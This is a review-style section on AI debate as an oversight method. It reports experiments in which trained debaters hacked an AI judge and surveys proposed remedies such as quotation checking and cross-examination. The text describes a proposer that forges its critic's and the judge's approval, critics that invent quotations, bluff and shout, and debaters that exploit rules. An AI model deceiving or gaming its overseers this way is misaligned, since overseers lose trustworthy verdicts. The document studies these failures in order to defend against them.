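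The judge model alone solved 66.7 per cent of the problems the researchers kept back for testing. The proposer began slightly below this level and soon overtook it, as a new AI system might overtake the older one that supervises it. Training never updated the judge, so the debaters could keep exploiting any weakness they found.

During training, the model wrote several responses to the same situation, and the algorithm raised the probability of those that won more votes. The proposer and critic had opposed rewards, r and 1 − r, which never depended on the true answers. The researchers used those answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained a proposer without a critic and another whose reward came from the true answers. The second proposer's results set a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

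A rising reward can mean better solutions or better tricks. To detect judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues look for a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP count the correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the incorrect and correct answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0. Here are three invented judges, each with 75 correct and 25 incorrect answers to assess:

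| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers rejected | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 75 of 75 | 2 of 25 | 77% | 0.25 |
| Fooled by the critic | 10 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 34% | 0.13 |

The MCC separates the first two judges much more clearly than accuracy does.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

Without a critic, accuracy on the test problems peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while the proposer's reward kept rising. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed a little under half of the gap:

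(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The correlation between verdicts and truth also held up much longer with a critic. The researchers consider this and the lasting accuracy more important than the two extra points. On tasks without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

The evidence comes from three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

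The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower training could by itself delay judge hacking. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seed, so they don't rule this out, though slower training is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak.

The proposer hacked the judge faster when the judge had to pick the better of two solutions, neither of which responded to the other, than when it saw one solution at a time. The judge therefore seems to need someone to point out what is wrong with a solution. Elasky and colleagues likewise concluded from debates between untrained debaters that a critic mainly helps the judge withhold reward from bad answers.

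### A proposer that speaks for its critic

The proposer without a critic learned to use authoritative language, skip steps and declare problems flawed, even though it was told in its prompt that every problem was solvable. It also learned to impersonate either the judge or Bob, who took no part in these runs. Impersonation appeared in about 90 per cent of cases by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all cases by 60 per cent of the way through. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

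One sample transcript is about a boss who puts nine letters, one at a time, on top of a secretary's pile. The secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch we learn that letter 8 is done, and the question is how many typing orders are possible that afternoon. The proposer notes that any of letters 1 to 7 may still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumes that letter 9 always comes next.

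But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places or be finished already. Adding up the cases from k = 0 to k = 7 gives

Σ C(7, k) × (k + 2) = 704

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose which k letters remain. The proposer never considers this. It reviews its own work in Bob's name ("The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws."), explains on the judge's behalf how easy the argument is to follow, and finishes by saying that it is confident and wants its reward. The judge goes through the same steps, calls the reasoning sound and accepts 128.

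This forged concession exploits the rule that a judge may treat a point as settled if both sides accept it. A real critic could have overturned the answer by asking what happens if letter 9 is already done. In the debate runs, the proposer no longer impersonated anyone in its late solutions, although it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed. It may have stopped the impersonation because inventing Bob's approval is pointless when the judge is about to read Bob's objections.

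### Critics that stop conceding

Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was right. By the end they rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions.

Training to win discourages concessions, which is mildly reassuring if the worry is that a debater will give way under pressure. But it also discourages honest concessions, and the researchers did not test whether goading could make a trained debater drop a correct point.

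With the standard judge, the critics relied on two kinds of objection. Some pointed out steps the proposer skipped or didn't justify, which convinced the judge. Others quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. These quibbles occasionally won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

Two of the sample transcripts show how little a critic's tone reveals about whether the criticism is correct. In one, the proposer calculates the minimum of an expression as about 15.86. The critic says the solution contains a "single, outcome-changing error": the value depends on a cubic equation having three positive roots, but in that case the equation has only one real root. The critic is right (the true minimum is about 15.97), and the judge works through the algebra and agrees.

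In the other transcript, the proposer correctly finds that x can be 64 or 1/4. The critic again claims to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", this time in a special case that the proposer handled correctly. The judge checks the case and rejects the objection. The phrase comes from the critic's prompt, so true and false objections begin with the same confident words, and the judge can tell them apart only by doing the mathematics.

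### Word limits and what they cost

These results depend on a limit on the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured verbose arguments. In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. So they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. They expect debate training to lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players in some way.

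The limits did not remove the rhetoric. With a 150-word limit, critics became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The blog post describes critics that wrote in capitals and demanded a ruling against the proposer because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

A word limit cuts evidence as well as bluster. The objection about the cubic equation fits easily into 100 words, but the researchers worry that the limit stops critics from explaining subtle errors in long proofs. The problem would be much worse in the debates that Irving and colleagues imagined, about proofs thousands of pages long.

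### Heated rebuttals and better verdicts

To see how debate works with a less capable supervisor, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer solve most problems on its own, so it had to rely on the debaters.

The critics responded by bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. They routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, using bold text and capitals for emphasis. When they did have a valid objection, it was nearly always that the proposer had copied something incorrectly.

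The researchers then gave the proposer a rebuttal, which it used to escalate with bold text, capitals and accusations against the critic. But the verdicts also improved. The judge stayed reliable longest when there was a rebuttal, and longer with only a critique than with neither. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, it almost matched the accuracy reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

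A debate can become more heated and more reliable at the same time, and the most likely explanation is that the rebuttal also contains information. The proposer knows what it wrote and can point out a false quotation, while a judge limited to 50 words and no private reasoning may not check. In the sample transcript, the critic names no error but urges the judge to look hard at the proposer's calculus. The proposer calls this "baseless" and says that the critic is misrepresenting the argument, but it also restates the derivative and explains what its sign shows. The judge rules correctly for the proposer. Kenton and colleagues also noticed that the weakened judge concentrated more on mathematical details when there were rebuttals, which fits this explanation.

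The two sides' rhetoric may also have cancelled out. In the earlier model of escalation, with evidence of 1 and a critic who is the honest side half the time, the right side wins 72.6 per cent of the time on average if only the critic escalates, with a bonus of 0.35. If the proposer escalates too and no evidence is lost, this rises to just 73.1 per cent. With a bonus of 2, which might be realistic for an easily swayed judge, the same change raises the figure from 61 to 73 per cent. This could help explain why rebuttals gave no advantage with the standard judge, which was already harder to sway.

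Two other explanations fit less well. A rebuttal might discourage critics from bluffing, but the researchers report that the critiques looked much the same with and without it. Or the judge might simply believe the proposer because the proposer speaks last. The judge would then accept more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its verdicts would probably not correlate better with the truth.

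The experiment added the information and the heated language together, so it can't show their separate effects. Another model could rewrite the rebuttals in plain language, and the same judge could then read both versions. If the plain rebuttals worked as well, the capital letters would have made no difference.

It is also unclear how common the shouting was. The researchers analyzed the transcripts with a partly automated method and reported a frequency only for impersonation. None of the five sample transcripts shows an invented quotation or a debater attacking the other in capital letters. The rebuttal also slowed the judge's decline but did not stop it.

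### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer and let it make any argument as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. They still find the critic's use of capital letters discouraging, since a critic that wins by shouting may not be looking for real flaws.

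A proposer can learn from a judge that falls for lies. Suppose a dishonest critic persuades the judge to reject most solutions, so that it accepts only 30 per cent of correct ones and 10 per cent of incorrect ones. A correct solution is still three times as likely to be rewarded as an incorrect one. Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they told critics to mislead the weakened judge. These critics invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge kept believing them, yet the proposer improved about as much as with ordinary critics.

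This defence works only if nobody relies on the judge's verdict. An overseer who uses a debate to check an answer needs the judge to be right about it, and a judge that rejects 70 per cent of correct solutions would be of little use.

### Why persuasion is easy to learn

A trick that persuades the judge probably works on every problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. Kenton and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained on a fifth of their data. When they rewarded the proposer according to the true answers, it did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. This gap was much smaller when they rewarded it according to the judge's votes. Learning to persuade the judge seems to transfer to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does, so even a few questions that reward rhetoric could teach a model to use it everywhere.

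In a separate test, the researchers trained only the critic and gave it the true answers as a guide. When trained to say whether a solution was correct, it learned to do so reasonably well. When trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or changed too rarely. A critic may therefore be able to identify a wrong solution and still fail to convince the judge. Ordinary debate training also rewards the critic for making solutions look bad, even when they are correct.

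The escalation seemed to stop eventually, at least with a 100-word limit. The researchers matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Critics clearly improved for roughly the first quarter of training, and proposers for about the first 40 per cent. After that, neither consistently beat earlier versions of the other. Nor did they seem to cycle through tactics, each learning to beat the other's latest one.

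### A similar experiment with a worse outcome

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar 2026 experiment, which also used competition mathematics and a weaker judge. The critic learned to win with spurious objections. The proposer's answers improved, but the judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. Critics condemned nearly every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debates, some critics first agreed with the proposer and then attacked in their final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

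Kenton and colleagues blame the difference partly on the problems, which were so easy for the starting model that it had little left to learn. They think this is why the other researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A critic can still learn to sound outraged when it can't find a real error, either because there isn't one or because it has too few tokens to look for one.

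The order of speeches probably mattered too. The critic spoke last in the longer debates of that experiment, while in the DeepMind debates with a rebuttal the proposer spoke last and could answer whatever the critic had invented. The DeepMind critics also had strict word limits and, in the main runs, a judge that reasoned at length. With the weakened judge and no rebuttal, they behaved much like the critics in the other experiment. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to, since both suggest that a critic will bluff if the judge can't check its claims and nobody can answer them.

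### Choosing the best of many arguments

Training is expensive, and Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied a cheaper substitute in 2026. Instead of updating a model, the researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, then had a weaker model score the results. They calculated what would happen if each debater drew n responses at random and kept the one the judge liked best. The probability of keeping the response ranked k-th from the bottom out of N is

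(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2 per cent chance when n = 1 and an 18 per cent chance when n = 10.

When there was no critic, selecting programming solutions more strongly for the judge's approval meant that they won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and visual puzzles, but lowered it on proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics. Selecting the most effective critiques and rebuttals instead of typical ones made no significant difference overall.

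In one example, a program was meant to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. One critic tested the simplest case, with two arms of length one, where the program gives 6. The critic also calculated 6, so it said that the program was "accidentally" right, and the judge gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being correct. Another critic said that the answer should be 4 and that this "definitively breaks the formula", and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

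The program and the second critic are both wrong, because the answer is 5. The first step reaches one end, and each attempt to reach the other end takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The judge had to answer with a single word and had no chance to work this out. Here the second critic's confident error led to the right verdict, but an equally confident miscalculation could lead the judge to reject a correct program.

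Arcadia Alignment's finding that a typical critic is good enough seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic helped no more than having none. The results probably differ because selecting from 50 solutions, as Arcadia Alignment did, can only find tricks that the model already uses fairly often. Over many rounds of training, a proposer can learn new tricks, including ways to get past a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges another limit, which is that selecting separately for each problem can't show how one trick might spread to every problem. Its main results also come from just 28 problems, and the debaters had no private reasoning. The study is better evidence that a critic and a rebuttal can help than it is of what debaters learn to say.

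### An earlier success with checked quotations

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had more encouraging results. They trained a small Llama model to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The debaters had assigned sides, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. The model wrote alternative speeches for the same side, and training taught it to prefer one speech over another with probability

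σ(γr₀ − γr₁)

where r₀ and r₁ are the judge's expected confidence in that side after each speech, and γ sets how much a difference counts. The formula rewards anything that raises the judge's confidence, whether a better quotation or a bolder claim.

Judge accuracy still rose by four percentage points after the debaters were trained to win, but it did not rise when the researchers trained consultants to persuade the judge unopposed. Arnesen and colleagues see signs that training led the debaters to argue better, but one of their transcripts also shows some overclaiming. In a debate about why a family is travelling through space, one trained debater says the story explicitly states that they are missionaries, and the other says it explicitly states that they want money. Neither debater's opening quotation gives a reason for the trip. Each then accuses the other of "a misinterpretation" of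 a character's words.

Neither debater became abusive, but each spoke only twice, and they gave their opening speeches simultaneously. Quotations were checked against the story, so debaters could still mislead the judge about what a quotation meant but couldn't invent one. This ruled out the fabrications that worked so well on DeepMind's weakened judge.

### Why mathematics may flatter debate

The DeepMind judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems without help. When a critic claimed to have found an irrefutable flaw, the judge could often check by doing the calculation itself. Few of the tasks developers want to use debate for allow this kind of check. A judge reading a report on public policy may have nothing to calculate, and Kenton and colleagues expect that it would be much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive or merely plausible ones in such cases.

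Mathematics made the judge's task harder in one respect, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning, and a faulty argument can still reach the right answer. So after finding an error, the judge might have to solve the whole problem to know whether the answer was wrong. If the debate were about the reasoning, finding one error would be enough to decide it.

The judge and the debaters also came from the same family of models. A human judge might react differently to capitals and accusations, but these runs provide no evidence on whether they would be persuasive or off-putting.

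For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using a more powerful AI judge as a stand-in for the truth. This would detect tricks that fool only the weaker judge. But if the same emphatic language swayed both judges, their verdicts would agree and the judge hacking would go unnoticed.

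## Rules that could keep a debate on the evidence

Word limits kept the critics in Kenton and colleagues' training runs from winning almost every debate, but some critics still shouted within the limit. Other rules, most of them still proposals, control what debaters can present as evidence or what the judge gets to read. Checking quotations is one of the simplest of these rules and has the best support from judged AI debates.

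### Checked quotations

In Khan and colleagues' debates about short stories, a program checked each quotation against the story and labelled it verified only if it matched. The judge couldn't read the story but saw the labels and was told to trust only verified quotations.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by removing parts of the system, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debaters and judge. When the debaters could argue but not quote, accuracy fell because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When they could quote but not argue, accuracy was much higher than when they could do both, so the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side more than the right one. The researchers kept the prose anyway because people find debates that include it more natural to read. The quote-only result supports restricting rhetoric, although the removed prose included honest explanation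 as well as bluster.

A verified quotation can still mislead. If a character says "I killed him" and the next page reveals that he was describing a dream, the quotation still matches the text, so somebody has to quote the next page. Lone consultants in the same study had the same quotation tool, but the AI judge was right only 54 per cent of the time after hearing from one, compared with 76 per cent after a debate. When human judges got a consultancy wrong, most often they had failed to get the key quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Their mistakes in debates were usually caused by a weak case from the honest side, often with poorly chosen quotations. Checking quotations therefore needs to be combined with an opponent who keeps searching the text, which a debater may not do while busy answering taunts.

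Checking quotations also helps only partly with appeals to authority, because it can confirm what an expert wrote but not whether the expert is right. It does show when a claim about "every serious number theorist" has no text to support it, but this helps only if the judge takes it into account. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions, so it may be safer to delete such quotations before the judge sees them.

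Quotations are easy to check against a fixed text. A simple search would have caught the ones that DeepMind's AI critics invented, because the solution they claimed to quote was part of the debate. Khan and colleagues expect debaters in other fields to need different tools, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. They also warn that a strong model may know things that no source can easily confirm.

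### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

A debater can also avoid the evidence by refusing to give a definite answer. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this problem in *Writeup*, which covers debates about physics that they ran between people at OpenAI in 2019. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice's density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a question in return, to stall and take control of the conversation. A debater can use a taunt to do the same.

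The researchers responded by giving the debates more structure. Each side supports its position with two to four short claims, and the other side objects to some of them. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate mainly on the last round. By then the dispute should be narrow, and an insult from the first round should matter less.

They also added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a particular statement. The copy has not seen anything that happened later, so it can't adapt its answer to the current state of the debate.

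Their example is another count of primes. The dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and says that two of them are "between 5 and 10". That is true only if the range includes 5. If the copy says the range excludes 5, the claim is false. If it says the range includes 5, the total is wrong because it counts 5 twice. And if the copy gives different answers at different times, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

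For cross-examination of an AI debater, an overseer can make the copy by running the model again on an earlier part of the transcript. People can't be copied, so the researchers suggested substitutes, such as a teammate who has read only that part. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but they give no accuracy figures and did not test it on AI debaters. In theory, cross-examination lets debaters with unlimited computing power settle problems harder than those in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano later found that it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because questioning a debater can't reveal a flaw that neither side knows how to find.

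The researchers designed cross-examination to deal with evasion and ambiguity, but it might also limit the damage from goading. Suppose the debater who found 23 × 89 apologises after several insults and withdraws the answer. An overseer could ask a copy of the debater, saved before the insults, whether the multiplication is correct. If the copy says it is, and nobody has given an argument against it since the copy was saved, the judge can ignore the withdrawal.

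One cost is that the rule gives the questioner room to cherry-pick. A debater may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest copy answers carelessly 5 per cent of the time, an invented figure, the chance of at least one careless answer in ten is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce this problem but give the judge more to read.

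### Telling the judge to ignore style

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the judge's instructions. Kenton and colleagues did this, but bluffs in capital letters still persuaded their weakened judge. They did not report results without the sentence, so it may have helped somewhat.

Tests outside debate suggest that such instructions help only a little. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that persuasive language led all 14 AI judges tested to inflate the scores of some incorrect mathematical solutions, and that certain prompts only partly reduced the effect. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people preferred the answer with formatting, such as headings and bold text, in 57 per cent of pairs, while four of the five AI judges preferred it in 73 to 97 per cent. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the measured bias from 0.76 to 0.60 in one model and from 0.68 to 0.49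 in another.

This kind of instruction is aimed at escalation. It can't help an opponent who has already lost track of the argument, and it doesn't cover empty appeals to authority, which aren't a matter of style. It could also make the judge too suspicious, as the warnings in Elasky and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.

### Checklists for the judge

An overseer could tell judges what to assess before they give a verdict. Liu and colleagues suggest the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments. They borrow the idea from the scoring rubrics used in competitive debate and from research on courts, where they say such methods have made different judges' decisions more consistent. They did not test it on AI debates.

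Consistent judges aren't necessarily accurate, though. If they all tick "evidence supplied" after reading about the serious number theorists, they will all be wrong. It would be better to ask them questions they can answer from the transcript. Asking "What did this turn add to the last one?" would show that a debater only went from "prime" to "undeniably prime", and asking "Has anyone answered the multiplication?" would show that a debater taunted instead of replying.

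A checklist takes time, and a judge can complete one as carelessly as the gpt-oss judge filled in its table of test cases.

### Rewriting speeches in neutral language

A separate model could restate every speech plainly before the judge reads it. "2047 is prime", "2047 is undeniably prime" and "only a fraud would deny that 2047 is prime" would all become "2047 is prime", and the judge would read the same sentence three times with no new evidence. If the opponent also read only the plain version, it would not see the taunts, so neutral rewriting is one of the few remedies that could protect both the judge and the opponent. In training, it would also remove most of the reward for emphasis such as capital letters.

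Rewriting debaters' arguments in neutral language is still a proposal for judged AI debates. The closest test is the version of Khan and colleagues' debates that kept only the quotations, which removed the debaters' prose instead of rewriting it. Rewriting would not remove a false appeal to authority that is already neutral, such as "number theorists say that 2047 is prime", or calm falsehoods like those in Cai and colleagues' tests.

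The main risk is that the rewriter changes the argument. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, warns that the models' tendency towards a positive tone could even turn an argument against something into an argument for it. A rewriter might also make smaller but important changes, such as removing "this settles the question" from a speech that does settle it, or tidying up a bad argument until it looks respectable. It would need to copy numbers, formulas and quotations exactly. The debaters could check the new version for mistakes, but they could then end up arguing about the rewrite too.

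### Automatically generated critical questions

Walton's six questions about expert opinion are useful only if someone asks them, and an opponent limited to 100 words may prefer to make other points. A language model could ask them instead. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) gives the example of someone who argues that you don't need sunscreen today because a Dr Smith says it is unnecessary in May. The model's task is to write questions that expose the assumptions in such an argument.

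In 2025, thirteen teams competed to build systems that generate critical questions about speeches from real debates (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*). Each system produced three questions per speech. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the speech. The test used only 34 speeches, so each system produced 102 questions. About 69 of the winning system's questions were useful (67.6 per cent), compared with about 54 (52.9 per cent) for the better of the organisers' two simple baselines.

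Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025) describe the winning system in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*. One model wrote eight questions, half of them guided by descriptions of common types of argument, and a second model chose three. In trials with smaller models, 59.3 per cent of the chosen questions were useful, compared with 55.9 per cent for a random choice and 93.5 per cent for a perfect one. The models were evidently better at writing good questions than at recognising them. Using the descriptions made the questions better but less varied.

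Another team found that models tended to fail on emotionally charged speeches and on long ones covering several topics. That is a serious weakness for this purpose, because an overseer would most want the help in a heated debate.

If a neutral source asks the questions instead of the opponent, the opponent uses up no words on them, and the debater has less reason to treat them as an attack. These questions are best suited to challenging empty appeals to authority, but the source could also ask what new evidence supports a more confident claim.

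However, the competition did not test whether the questions help anyone reach the right verdict. In some of Khan and colleagues' debates, judges could ask the debaters their own questions after each round. Human judges were exactly as accurate as when they only read a transcript, and AI judges were less accurate. Questions based on Walton's work might do better, but at the current level about a third of them would be useless, and the debaters would still have to spend time answering them.

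### Joint inquiry instead of persuasion

A more radical remedy is to stop rewarding participants for defeating each other. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) calls for research on dialogues between people and AI to move from persuasion to inquiry. In the inquiry it describes, participants build arguments together and may attack their own, so nobody gains by provoking the other side or sounding more certain than the evidence allows.

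Their paper is a research plan without an experiment, and it assumes that participants are honest and put forward everything relevant that the rules allow. That is reasonable for the joint decisions they have in mind, but an overseer uses debate because it can't make this assumption. Inquiry also removes the second system's incentive to find flaws, and models that try to agree often abandon correct answers.

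Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, try a compromise in which models cross-examine each other and then revise their own positions. Each model keeps a list of claims with their supporting evidence and gives each item a strength between 0 and 1. No claim may be stronger than its weakest support, so a model can't become more certain about a claim without also defending a higher rating for the evidence. This is a direct rule against escalation, although the models choose the ratings themselves. The strength of a whole position is, by default,

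s = m × n / (n + 1)

where m is the average strength of its claims and n is the number of claims. The formula favours broad positions. A debater whose whole case is that 23 × 89 = 2047 has one claim of strength 1 and scores 0.5, while an opponent with four claims of strength 0.7 scores 0.56.

Giovannelli and Kent designed this system for questions on which better reasoning could in principle overturn any position, so it would be a poor way to decide whether a number is prime. Their experiments test how the models' beliefs change, for instance when the adjudicating model has different values, but can't show whether the final positions are true.

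*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* instead keeps the contest and proposes rules, borrowed from competitive human debate, to stop models from gaming it.

### Forecasters as moderators

An overseer could also leave the debate as it is and watch for signs of escalation. Tran and colleagues describe how forecasts of derailment on online forums can alert moderators so that they can step in early. They also describe ConvoWizard, a tool that shows people how likely their conversation is to derail and whether the reply they are drafting would raise or lower the tension, to help them notice the tension and edit the reply before posting it.

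A tool like ConvoWizard needs a forecaster that can tell when a conversation is calming down, or it will give useless feedback to people trying to make peace. Tran and colleagues therefore think Mistral may suit it better than Gemma2, although the two are about equally accurate. They recommend using forecasters with human supervision, not as independent moderators.

ConvoWizard is meant for people who might regret an angry reply. A debater trained to win might take a warning that its draft will provoke the opponent as a reason to use the draft. In AI debate it therefore seems better to alert the overseer, who could have the speech rewritten or question an earlier copy of the opponent. If few debates derailed, most alarms would be false, so the response has to take little effort and do no harm. Automatically penalising the debater would not meet that standard, because it would often punish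 an honest critic for asking hard questions.

The forum tools provide no evidence about verdicts, because forum discussions have no judge trying to find a known answer.

### Debaters that obey only the letter of a rule

The main objection to all these rules is that training could teach debaters to get around them. If the overseer penalises capital letters, a debater can announce a "single, outcome-changing error" in lower case. If debaters must quote, they can quote out of context. A penalty based on a forecaster would push debaters towards whatever kind of goading the forecaster misses.

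The DeepMind training runs show that an instruction has little lasting effect when the reward favors ignoring it. Kenton and colleagues told some proposers to give wrong answers. The proposers complied at first, and one wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But correct solutions won more votes, and after training these proposers reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. The critics likewise kept following an instruction only when it helped them win.

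Format rules can also backfire, even ones that seem likely to make a solution easier to check. In another experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to set out its solution in numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower than without the rule and then fell rapidly. The researchers speculate that the formatting left the proposer less capacity for the mathematics.

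One reply is that some rules don't depend on the debater's cooperation. Training can't make an invented quotation match the text, and a copy of the debater saved before a taunt can't react to it. Debaters can still exploit what these rules leave open, but even literal compliance is useful. A debater that quotes selectively at least gives its opponent a real passage to put back in context. Rules like "be civil" and "don't exaggerate" are much weaker, because someone has to judge whether the debater followed them, and the debater can learn to fool that judge too.

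An overseer can also keep some checks out of the reward. If a forecaster's alarms never affect the debaters' scores, training doesn't directly reward them for evading it. The overseer can then use the alarms to check whether the other rules are working. This protection weakens if developers keep choosing the models that set off the fewest alarms, because that can also select for models that evade the forecaster.

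Finally, the developers can look for loopholes before the debaters find them. Barnes and colleagues did this with human debaters. They ran debates, tried to break any rules that seemed to work, and redesigned the ones that failed. Trained AI debaters will probably find loopholes that people miss, so developers would need to repeat the process with them.

The table shows which of the three moves each remedy could counter and how far researchers have tested it.

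| Remedy | Goading | Appeal to authority | Escalation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked quotations | No | Partly, by confirming what a source says | Only if debaters may do nothing but quote | Tested in judged AI debates |
| Questioning an earlier copy | Possibly, by exposing concessions made under pressure | Partly, by making the debater name its experts | Little | Tried in debates between people; proposal for AI debaters |
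| Telling the judge to ignore style | No protection for the opponent | No | Partly | Used in judged AI debates, but with no reported comparison |
| Checklist for the judge | Partly, by showing what nobody has answered | Partly | Partly | Proposal |
| Neutral rewriting | Yes, if the opponent also reads the new version | No | Yes | Proposal |
| Generated critical questions | Little | Yes, if the questions are good | Partly | Tested on speeches; proposal for judged AI debates |
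| Joint inquiry | Removes the motive | Little | Removes the motive | Proposal; a related system tested on questions without known answers |
| Forecaster that alerts the overseer | Partly, if the goading is openly hostile | No | Only if it is hostile | Used on forums; proposal for judged AI debates |
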